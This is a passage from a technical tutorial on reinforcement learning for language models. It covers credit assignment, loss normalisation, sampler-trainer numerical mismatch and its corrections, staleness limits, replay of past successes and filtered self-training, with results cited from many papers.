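Cancelling digits is not a valid way to reduce a fraction and gives the right value here by luck, but the update still makes it more likely. The update also makes dividing by 16 less likely, although that step was correct and the mistake came later. Researchers call the problem of working out which parts of a rollout deserve its reward *credit assignment*. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) shows a similar case with a database query in which only the selected column was wrong. A training method that combined several rewards credited the entire query, including the wrong column.

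SFT would copy a bad step just as readily if a demonstration contained one, but a developer can check demonstrations beforehand.

### Why the errors average out

The same steps appear in other rollouts. On 14/48 + 1/2, cancelling the 4s turns the first fraction into 1/8, which is wrong. Suppose half the model's rollouts cancel and always fail, while the other half reduce the fraction properly and succeed 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.4. Proper reduction gets an advantage of +0.6 in four rollouts out of five and −0.4 in the other, which averages +0.4. Cancelling always gets −0.4. The updates therefore discourage proper reduction in one out of five rollouts that use it, but on average they reinforce it and discourage cancelling.

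More rollouts on 16/64 would not have helped, because both first steps lead to 1/4 and so have the same success rate. The bad method can be detected only on problems where cancelling the shared digit gives a wrong answer. Cancelling also works on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a model trained only on such fractions would learn to do it.

Longer outputs need more rollouts because each choice has a smaller effect on the reward. Suppose a two-way choice shifts the success rate by $d$. If $n$ rollouts split evenly between the options and about half of all rollouts succeed, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. For $d$ to be twice the standard error, $n$ must be about $4/d^2$, which is 400 when $d$ is 0.1. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is at most 1/4, so the variances contributed by independent choices can add up to no more than that. With $T$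 equally important choices, each can shift the success rate by at most $1/\sqrt T$, so at least $4T$ rollouts are needed, or 4,000 for a thousand choices. The rollouts can come from different prompts, since similar choices recur across prompts.

### Averaging the loss over rollouts or tokens

Training programs add up the token terms and divide by something, and the divisor affects what the model learns. The original GRPO divides each rollout's sum by that rollout's own length. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum length, and also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. For two correct and two wrong answers with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the weight on each token, in thousandths, is:

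| Divisor | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout's own length | +1.25 | +0.31 | −1.25 | −0.31 |
| Tokens in the group | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Constant of 1,000 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The uneven weights in the first row matter more than the overall scale, which the learning rate can compensate for. With the baseline $b$ held fixed, the update in that row follows the gradient of the average of $(r-b)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the rollout's length, instead of the gradient of the average reward. It therefore favors shorter answers when they are correct and longer answers when they are wrong.

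This offers another explanation for why the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during RL, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Outputs grew at first in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment changed both divisors at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links the growth to wrong answers, but through a different experiment. A supervised variant trained on right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers.

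The bias is easy to introduce by accident. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not divide by response length. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks, so dividing by length is harmless.

Length bias favours short outputs when a model trains only on successes and long ones when it trains only on failures, so it might also have distorted comparisons between the two. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated such a comparison with the corrected loss and found the same trends.

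### Updating only the tokens where the solution branches

Most tokens in a solution involve almost no choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at over a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.67 at only a fifth. The uncertain positions often held words that begin a new line of argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The near-certain ones held word endings and pieces of formulas.

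They then trained three models with DAPO, either on all tokens or on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores and lengths below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top fifth | Output length, all tokens | Output length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
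| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on the other four fifths alone did much worse. This is unsurprising, because a token with probability 0.999 gets a push of only 0.001 on its own logit, so near-certain tokens carry little signal. That explains why dropping them does no harm, but not why dropping them helps the larger models. Wang and colleagues credit better exploration, since entropy stayed higher. The outputs also became longer, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. The method also did better on Llama-3.1-8B, but both runs scored so low that the researchers consider this evidence less convincing.

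Selecting tokens by entropy reduces noise but does not correct the signs of their advantages. In the first example, the choice between cancelling and dividing would probably be a high-entropy token, and its advantage would still have the wrong sign.

### Estimating the value of a partial solution

A baseline can differ from token to token, and Liu and colleagues show that the expected update stays the same as long as each token's baseline depends only on the text before it. The natural choice is the *value* of that text, the average reward if the model continues from there. A token's advantage is then the value after it minus the value before it.

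For 14/48 + 1/2, the value is 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after a proper reduction and 0 after cancelling. If a rollout reduces the fraction properly and then adds wrongly, the first step gets an advantage of +0.4 and the second gets −0.8. These sum to −0.4, the rollout's ordinary advantage, but the update now reinforces the correct step and discourages only the mistake.

These values are hard to estimate. PPO trains a value network to do it, and Lambert notes that this network is itself a large language model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such networks on mathematics and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. This may be why GRPO loses little by omitting the value network.

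VinePPO estimates the value at each step of a rollout by generating several continuations from the text so far and averaging their rewards. It gave higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two small mathematics models. Each iteration usually took longer, but VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Most steps had almost no effect on the chance of success.

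The computation required rises quickly with length. With 50 steps and eight continuations from each, one rollout needs 400 extra continuations, which use as many tokens as 200 more rollouts if they average half the length of a full one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that feeding the text back into the model may not exactly restore its original state, so the estimates apply only to the procedure that produced them.

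Learned values may have failed because the task was too hard for the network. A partial solution is easier to judge if you know the answer. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) put privileged information, which the policy does not have, into the value model's prompt. They report that this assigned credit to individual tokens more accurately and improved the policy faster. They could also train the value model in advance on existing data, so that many runs would share the compute used to train it.

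Other methods don't estimate values but still estimate which tokens mattered. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the finished output through the model twice, once with the information the verifier uses and once without it, and gives more of the advantage to tokens whose predictions change. When the reward comes from a reward model, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses that model's derivatives to decide how strongly to update each position.

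### Rewarding steps and subtasks

A developer can also reward intermediate steps directly. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution, but training one requires human labels or another source of step-by-step judgements. Step rewards can also change the goal. If they are differences in value, they add up to the final reward minus a baseline, but a bonus of 0.1 for every sound step would reward a model for writing many sound steps and never finishing. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses step-level rewards only in a first stage, then trains on the final answer alone.

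*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward by subtask for agents that take many turns. The model grades its own rollout from 1 to 5 on each of a fixed list of subtasks and identifies the turn that decided each one. The training program divides the rollout's reward among the subtasks in proportion to each grade minus 1. It then subtracts the group's average for that subtask from each share and concentrates the result around the deciding turn.

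Suppose two rollouts of a science experiment both earn 0.4. The first has grades of 2 for gathering materials and 4 for interpreting the results, and the second has the reverse. The first reward splits into 0.1 and 0.3, and the second into 0.3 and 0.1. If these two rollouts were the whole group, GRPO would make no update, because their total rewards are equal. Splitting the rewards instead gives the first rollout −0.1 for gathering and +0.1 for interpretation, and the second the opposite. A rollout with a reward of 0 has nothing to divide, so the method cannot use the grades to distinguish its sound steps from the others. The method is therefore best suited to tasks with partial credit.

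Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks and compared the results with GRPO:

| Task | Gain in reward | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, experiments in a simulated laboratory | +11.5 points | −11% |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid with holes | +9.8 points | +139% |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several searches | within noise | +126% |
| DeepResearch, long research reports | within noise | +64% |

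The gains were largest where the subtask advantages within a rollout often had different signs and the deciding turns were far apart. This supports the explanation that the gains came from better credit assignment. But the full method also retries some failed rollouts and adds supervised training on the successful retries, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and the list of subtasks took several attempts to write for each task.

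The retries also use branching. A retry starts from a chosen turn of the failed rollout, and both versions share the tokens before that turn. Because these shared tokens cannot explain a difference in reward, the program leaves the retry's copy of them out of the update. Starting partway through also requires generating fewer tokens, which made the ScienceWorld steps faster despite the extra grading.

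### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts a ceiling on what a policy-gradient update can reveal about the task. Once the policy has produced a rollout, its log-probability gradient is the same whatever the verifier rewards, so information about the reward can enter only through the advantage. With a pass-or-fail reward, that is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

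bits per rollout, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A demonstration carries roughly 1 bit per token, judging by typical training losses. At 10,000 tokens, that makes up to 10,000 bits against at most 1. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with pretraining, at about 3 bits per token, and puts RL on tasks that need a million tokens at around a millionth as much information per unit of computation.

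Both figures are upper limits, and they measure different things. The figure for demonstrations is the information needed to memorise the text, including wording irrelevant to the task. Neighbouring tokens may also push the parameters in nearly the same direction. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this point about training in which a teacher model grades every token, and warns that counting tokens can greatly overestimate the reusable signal. The RL figure assumes a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, and would be higher with partial credit or step rewards.

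Demonstrations can teach much faster than reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built a test on diagnosing failures in AI training runs. After SFT on 1,200 demonstrations, the model scored 0.785 on the harder part of the test, while 15 steps of GRPO raised the untrained model's score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a short run, but 60 steps of GRPO after SFT also produced no detectable gain on problems like those in training. The remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every sample, so few groups had the differing rewards that GRPO learns from.

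On the other hand, a model that can nearly do a task may need very little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that RL's few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of a demonstration's bits do not. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes (208 bits). On school mathematics problems, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. The 90,000 rollouts in such an RL run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the whole update fits into 208. Some of the gain may come from better answer formatting, since the untrained model scored 88% on the same benchmark in another of the paper's set-ups.

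## Keeping the sampled outputs matched to the model being updated

The policy gradient formula assumes that rollouts come from the model being updated. This is almost never exactly true in practice, because the sampler and the trainer are separate programs. A sampler such as vLLM generates one token at a time for many prompts, while a trainer such as Megatron processes whole texts at once. Each splits its sums across processors to suit its own work. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in one very coarse 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*).

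Rounding errors are much smaller in the usual 16-bit formats, but they spread. When Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, the two programs computed different probabilities for 88% of the sampled tokens, even with identical weights. The typical difference was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. Changing a single number in the model's first layer by one rounding unit produced most of the usual mismatch in the tokens that followed. This is partly because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a rounding error can change which ones.

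Developers often *quantise* the sampler, storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it runs faster. The trainer keeps the full format, so the gap between the two widens.

The third source is *staleness*. Some rollouts take far longer than others, and in agent tasks a few can last for days. In asynchronous training, the trainer keeps updating the model while the sampler generates rollouts, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up during generation from the lag added while a finished rollout waits in a queue.

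### Drift and signal

Let $\pi$ be the trainer's distribution over the next token and $\mu$ the sampler's. For a token drawn from $\mu$, let $g$ be its log-probability gradient under $\pi$, and let $r$ be the reward or advantage of its rollout. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[r\,g] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(r,\,g)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

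The signal depends on which tokens go with higher rewards, while the drift depends on the rewards only through their average. When the sampler and trainer match, the average of $g$ is zero, so the drift disappears.

Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a slightly inaccurate sampler gives them 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. As with truncated sampling, the average log-probability gradient is the sampler's probabilities minus the trainer's:

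$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] = (0.05,\ -0.03,\ -0.02).$$

The update makes A more likely even though A did no better than B or C. SFT on the sampler's outputs would give the same push.

If the sampler stayed fixed, the trainer would settle at 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. But the training program regularly copies the trainer's weights to the sampler, and each copy has the same inaccuracy. The sampler therefore moves further towards A, and the trainer moves with it. If the sampler's error in the logits stays constant and each step has size 1, the trainer's probability for A rises from 0.70 to 0.82 after 10 steps, 0.94 after 50 and 0.97 after 100.

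Subtracting the average reward would remove the drift in this one-token example, but not in longer outputs, where drift arises separately at each token. Suppose half of all rollouts for a prompt succeed, but 90% succeed if they begin with a certain good step. After that step, the expected advantage is +0.4, so updates on every later token tend to move the trainer towards the sampler, even when the token has no effect on the answer. After a mistake that guarantees failure, the expected advantage is −0.5, and the trainer moves away from the sampler.

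### Why supervised training tolerates other models' outputs

SFT often trains on text from people or other models, which can differ from the model's own output far more than rounding errors would cause. To find out why RL is more sensitive to mismatch, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They created a mismatch by slightly altering the sampler's weights, then compared reward schemes in live training and on a fixed set of old rollouts.

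On the fixed data, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. In live training, those rewards were the least stable and group-centred rewards, as in GRPO, were the most stable.

Training on fixed data with rewards of 1 and 0 is SFT on the successful outputs. The model moves towards the source of those outputs, and the process converges because the source is fixed. In live training, the source is an imperfect copy of the model that changes whenever the model does, so the model can keep drifting. This drift scales with the average reward. All-positive rewards make the average large, and group-centred rewards reduce it.

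Another reason negative rewards cause trouble on fixed data is that a penalised output stays in the data set, so training can keep lowering its probability without limit. In live training, the model soon stops producing the output, so the penalties end. Saved rollouts therefore can't replace fresh ones, and one attempt to repeat an RL run on its saved rollouts failed.

### Importance weights

The exact correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by an *importance weight*, the trainer's probability for the rollout divided by the sampler's:

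$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the example, the weights for A, B and C are 0.93, 1.18 and 1.25. With these weights, a constant reward produces a zero update on average.

A rollout's weight is the product of its token ratios, so it can become extreme when the rollout is long. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher than the sampler's at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000, and that rollout dominates the batch. Developers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio, which corrects the choice of that token but not the text before or after it. They also limit the ratios. *Truncated* importance sampling uses $\min(\pi/\mu,\ C)$, often with $C = 2$. *Masked* importance sampling drops tokens or whole rollouts whose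 ratio is outside a set range. Both methods leave some of the drift uncorrected. Li and Liu (2025) describe the two dangers as bias, which pushes the model towards the wrong solution, and variance, which can stall training.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound method should be able to reach nearly 100% training accuracy on them. Uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncated token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Masking whole rollouts kept training stable and reached 95%, but progress was slow because the weights varied widely.

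Computing the weights can require an extra pass through the trainer. Qi and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the computation needed for training, and Zhu and colleagues measured 15% to 21% more time per step.

### Clipping

The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO limits how far repeated updates can exploit one batch. If $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch began, and $A$ is the advantage, each token contributes

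$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Besides the limit on rewarded tokens described earlier, this includes one for penalised tokens, which stop contributing to the update once their probability has fallen by the proportion $\varepsilon$. A truncated importance weight, by contrast, still gives a token beyond the limit a push, but of limited size. Clipping itself costs almost nothing. (Researchers have also proposed it as an explanation of why some models improve when their rewards are random.)

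In standard GRPO, the trainer computes both probabilities in $\rho$, so the ratio reflects changes in the weights but not differences in how the trainer and sampler compute probabilities. Marek and Ryabinin used the sampler's recorded probabilities as the denominator instead. With the PPO and DAPO clipping rules, training then still worked when the sampler was refreshed only every 64 updates, but it collapsed when the sampler was quantised to 8-bit integers or had random noise in its weights.

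A fixed clipping range also works less well as rollouts get older. *Stale but Stable* argues that a narrow range limits learning from reliable tokens, while a wide one lets stale tokens influence the update too much. Its method narrows the range as staleness grows.

### Making the two programs agree

Another approach is to reduce the mismatch at its source by changing the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but coarse steps: the next number after 1 is 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is 1.00098. Qi and colleagues found that using FP16 for both programs made the mismatch over a whole rollout about 24 times smaller, with no loss of speed. With FP16, policy gradient with plain importance weights reached 99% accuracy on their test problems. It also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best correction in BF16.

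FP16 cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, which may cause problems in very large models. Training in BF16 and sampling in the 32-bit format FP32 was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

Zhu and colleagues made the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities. Earlier systems did this by forcing both to add numbers in the same order, which could reduce training speed by up to 91%. Their system, Unimatch, makes the order irrelevant. Where possible, each processor computes complete results, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, the system converts partial results to integers, whose sums do not depend on the order. Over 300 training steps, the sampler and trainer gave identical probabilities for all 16.6 billion tokens.

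| Training of Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 at step 300 | Change in time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.2% | none |
| Truncated importance weights | 4.0% | +15% to +21% |
| Several corrections combined, from step 200 | 35.8% | +35% to +47% |
| Exact agreement | 36.7% | −2% to +4% |

The uncorrected run peaked near step 220 and then collapsed, and truncated weights delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. The combined corrections left 27% to 56% of the mismatch in place but still prevented collapse for the 100 steps in which they were active. Training may therefore not need exact agreement, though each result comes from a single run. Unimatch also used 21% to 34% more peak memory in a long training step, and new types of network layer may need new code in both programs.

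*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which sampling and training share one engine and one set of weights. Both compute the final logits in FP32, and the trainer reuses the expert choices recorded during sampling. A small numerical gap remains between sampling and training.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates can suppress it. Numerical agreement alone cannot solve staleness, because a sampler can reproduce old weights exactly and still be behind the model being updated.

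### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's own method, *score centering*, subtracts the average log-probability gradient under the sampler from that of each sampled token:

$$r\,\big(g - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\big).$$

This removes the drift while keeping the signal. In the example, the push from sampling B changes from (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) to (−0.75, +0.83, −0.08). The new values are B's log-probability gradient under the sampler's probabilities instead of the trainer's. With a constant reward, the pushes from A, B and C now cancel on average. Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on which token was sampled, it avoids the extreme values that importance weights can take.

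The exact calculation requires the sampler's probability for every possible next token. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. The method therefore records probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fills in the rest from the trainer's distribution, which kept its running time within 1% of the other methods'.

Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three levels of sampler compression. With an 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy. When they also compressed the sampler's stored calculations for earlier tokens to a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated weights 51%. At the most severe level, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less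 than 5%. These figures measure the compressed sampler's own answers, so some of the decline may come from the compression rather than worse training.

The experiments used short outputs and deliberately large mismatches to stand in for smaller mismatches over longer runs. Removing drift was enough to keep training stable, which supports drift as a cause of collapse. But the remaining signal still reflects the sampler's behavior rather than the trainer's. When the sampler was refreshed only every 64 updates, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked weights.

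### Score centering with a KL penalty

Old rollouts also give a wrong estimate of an action's value when its payoff depends on later actions. In Crafter, a survival game, gathering a resource is useful only if the player later makes something with it. If the old policy never made anything with the resource, gathering it looks worthless, even though the current policy might use it well. Neither score centering nor token weights correct for this.

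Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, therefore keep the trainer close to the sampler. At each token, they subtract a penalty from the objective,

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

with $\beta = 0.01$ in most experiments. Like drift, the penalty pulls the trainer towards the sampler, but its strength is fixed and small, whereas the strength of the drift varies with the expected reward. They tested the method on six interactive tasks, with three runs each. Every method in the table also uses importance weights, and both versions of score centering truncate them.

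| Task | PPO clipping | Score centering | Score centering with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | 74.8 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
| TextWorld, cooking games | 99.7 | 92.1 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld, using apps | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI, following instructions in a grid | 1.8 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter | 9.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Craftax, a similar survival game | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The penalty brought large gains on BabyAI and Crafter, but the differences on AppWorld were about as large as the variation between runs. Without importance weights, score centering with the penalty reached only 0.9 on Crafter, so the penalty alone does not explain the gain there. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base, adding the penalty changed accuracy by less than one point.

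In software engineering, whether the penalty helped depended on the learning rate. At a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the penalty raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, from 36.0% to 54.5% when combined with truncated weights. At half that rate, it lowered the score from 59.1% to 54.8%. Training with truncated weights but without score centering gave about 52% at both rates. Each figure comes from one training run.

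Bai and colleagues also question the shortcut of recording only 128 tokens, which Marek and Ryabinin found worked as well as the full calculation. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, estimating the average from tokens drawn at random from the sampler gave higher final scores than the shortcut in every comparison.

### Limits on staleness

A developer can reduce staleness by refreshing the sampler more often, but how much staleness a run tolerates depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied staleness and learning rate for two small Llama models from 2024, using GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. The table shows the number of updates before training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

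| Updates between refreshes | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. A sampler refreshed half as often therefore needs roughly half the learning rate.

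Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate can therefore either make a run stable or double the time before it fails. The collapse times agree less exactly than they appear to, because the researchers could date each collapse only to the nearest refresh. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long at each of the three rates that collapsed, so the limits have to be measured again for each model and set-up.

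Discarding rollouts that are too old is another option, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* warns that this may remove more of the harder problems, because longer rollouts accumulate more lag as the model writes them. The model would then practise mainly on problems with short solutions.

### Reusing past successes

Lambert notes that policy-gradient methods normally learn from recent samples and do not keep old ones. Most rollouts contribute to only one round of updates, which is wasteful when successes are rare. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) saves successful rollouts and reuses them later in the run.

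Half of each batch is new problems and half is problems from the store. For a stored problem, the group contains one old success and seven fresh rollouts. The method favours stored problems that the model recently solved about half the time, and uses the saved solution with the lowest entropy under the current model. It drops a problem from the store once the model solves it in every rollout.

The saved rollout is off-policy, so each of its tokens has a ratio $w$, its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In place of clipping, the objective uses

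$$\frac{w}{w+0.1}\,A.$$

Differentiating this shows that a token whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its old value is pushed about three times as hard as one whose probability is unchanged. The update therefore favours parts of the old solution that the model has become less likely to write, which helps preserve variety.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replay raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.3% to 48.3%, and on three other reasoning benchmarks from 56.4% to 58.3%. Across five models, the average gains were larger, at 3.5 and 7.6 points. These averages include Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed under ordinary RL, so the larger gains come partly from avoiding that collapse. Llama rarely succeeded at first, and replaying its few early successes gave it something to learn from.

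When replayed problems made up three quarters of each batch, the model did worse than with no replay. Replay can also compound mistakes, because it repeatedly reinforces right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Zhan and colleagues saw models adding useless blocks of code to mathematics solutions and traced this to high-entropy rollouts stored for replay. Replaying low-entropy solutions reduces this risk, as does waiting to begin replay until the model solves 35% of a batch.

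### Which measurements warn of collapse

The mismatch is the most useful early warning of collapse. A training program can measure it by recording the difference between the trainer's and sampler's log-probabilities for each sampled token, before the first update on a batch. In Zhu and colleagues' collapsed runs, the mismatch began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the reward or the gradient's size changed. Qi and colleagues also saw it grow before every collapse, while it stayed bounded in stable runs.

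The sampler more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does, so the trainer's log-probabilities for the chosen tokens are slightly lower on average than the sampler's. Random errors partly cancel over a long output, but this consistent bias adds up. It made up 7% to 10% of the average mismatch during normal training and 51% when training began to collapse.

Reward is a poor warning sign of training problems. Song and colleagues saw both training and validation rewards rise in runs that later collapsed. When the sampler is stale, the training reward also measures an older model, and Bai and colleagues found that this reward could hide damage to the current one. Testing the trainer's latest weights on held-out problems avoids that delay.

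Song and colleagues also measured whether successive gradients pointed in similar directions. In runs well beyond the stable limit, the gradients stayed aligned for much of training. In runs close to the limit, alignment first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the time of the collapse, leaving little time to react.

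## Supervised training on filtered or saved outputs

Several methods lie between RL and learning from demonstrations. They differ in where the outputs come from and in what determines how much training raises or lowers each output's probability.

| Method | Who writes the outputs | What decides the push |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | Nothing; every output counts equally |
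| Filtered self-training | The model, often an earlier version | A verifier keeps or drops each output |
| Preference pairs | The model, an earlier version or another model | A comparison of two outputs |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher's probability for each token |
| RL | The current model | The advantage of each output |

### Keeping only the successes

In filtered self-training, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers each prompt several times, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and SFT raises the probability of the rest. The first update after sampling is exactly a policy gradient with no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient weights each right answer's log-probability gradient by 1 and each wrong answer's by 0, which has the same effect as deleting the wrong answers. If the model in the running example samples A,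 A, A and B, only B stays, and averaging over the four samples gives a push of (−0.175, +0.2, −0.025), compared with (−0.1875, +0.1875, 0) when the group mean was subtracted.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out this connection while training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason before answering. Each round sampled new solutions, kept those with the right answer, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer directly. The loop stalls when the model gets none of the remaining problems right. For those problems, *STaR* showed the model the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. RAFT, a similar method from 2023, samples several answers per prompt and keeps training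 the current model instead of restarting.

The equivalence weakens as training continues on the same outputs. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the inequality $u \ge 1+\log u$ to show that

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,r(y)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)\right].$$

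On the right-hand side, only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters, and only successes contribute, so SFT on the successes raises a lower bound on the success rate. If B is the only right answer and had probability 0.2 at sampling, the bound starts at 0.2, equal to the success rate. It then rises more slowly, to 0.38 when the success rate is 0.5 and 0.50 when the success rate is 0.9. Drawing new samples from the updated model makes the bound equal to the success rate again.

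*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a trade-off in training without failed outputs. The objective has an upper limit, so training cannot diverge as it can when it keeps penalising old outputs. But the model also stays closer to the one that generated the data, which limits how much it can improve before the next round of sampling.

The number of correct answers the filter keeps per prompt also affects how much each prompt counts in training. If the filter keeps every correct answer, each prompt counts in proportion to its success rate, so easy prompts dominate the data. If it keeps the same number of correct answers for every prompt, the first update follows MaxRL's objective, which gives hard prompts more weight.

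### Filtering compared with full RL

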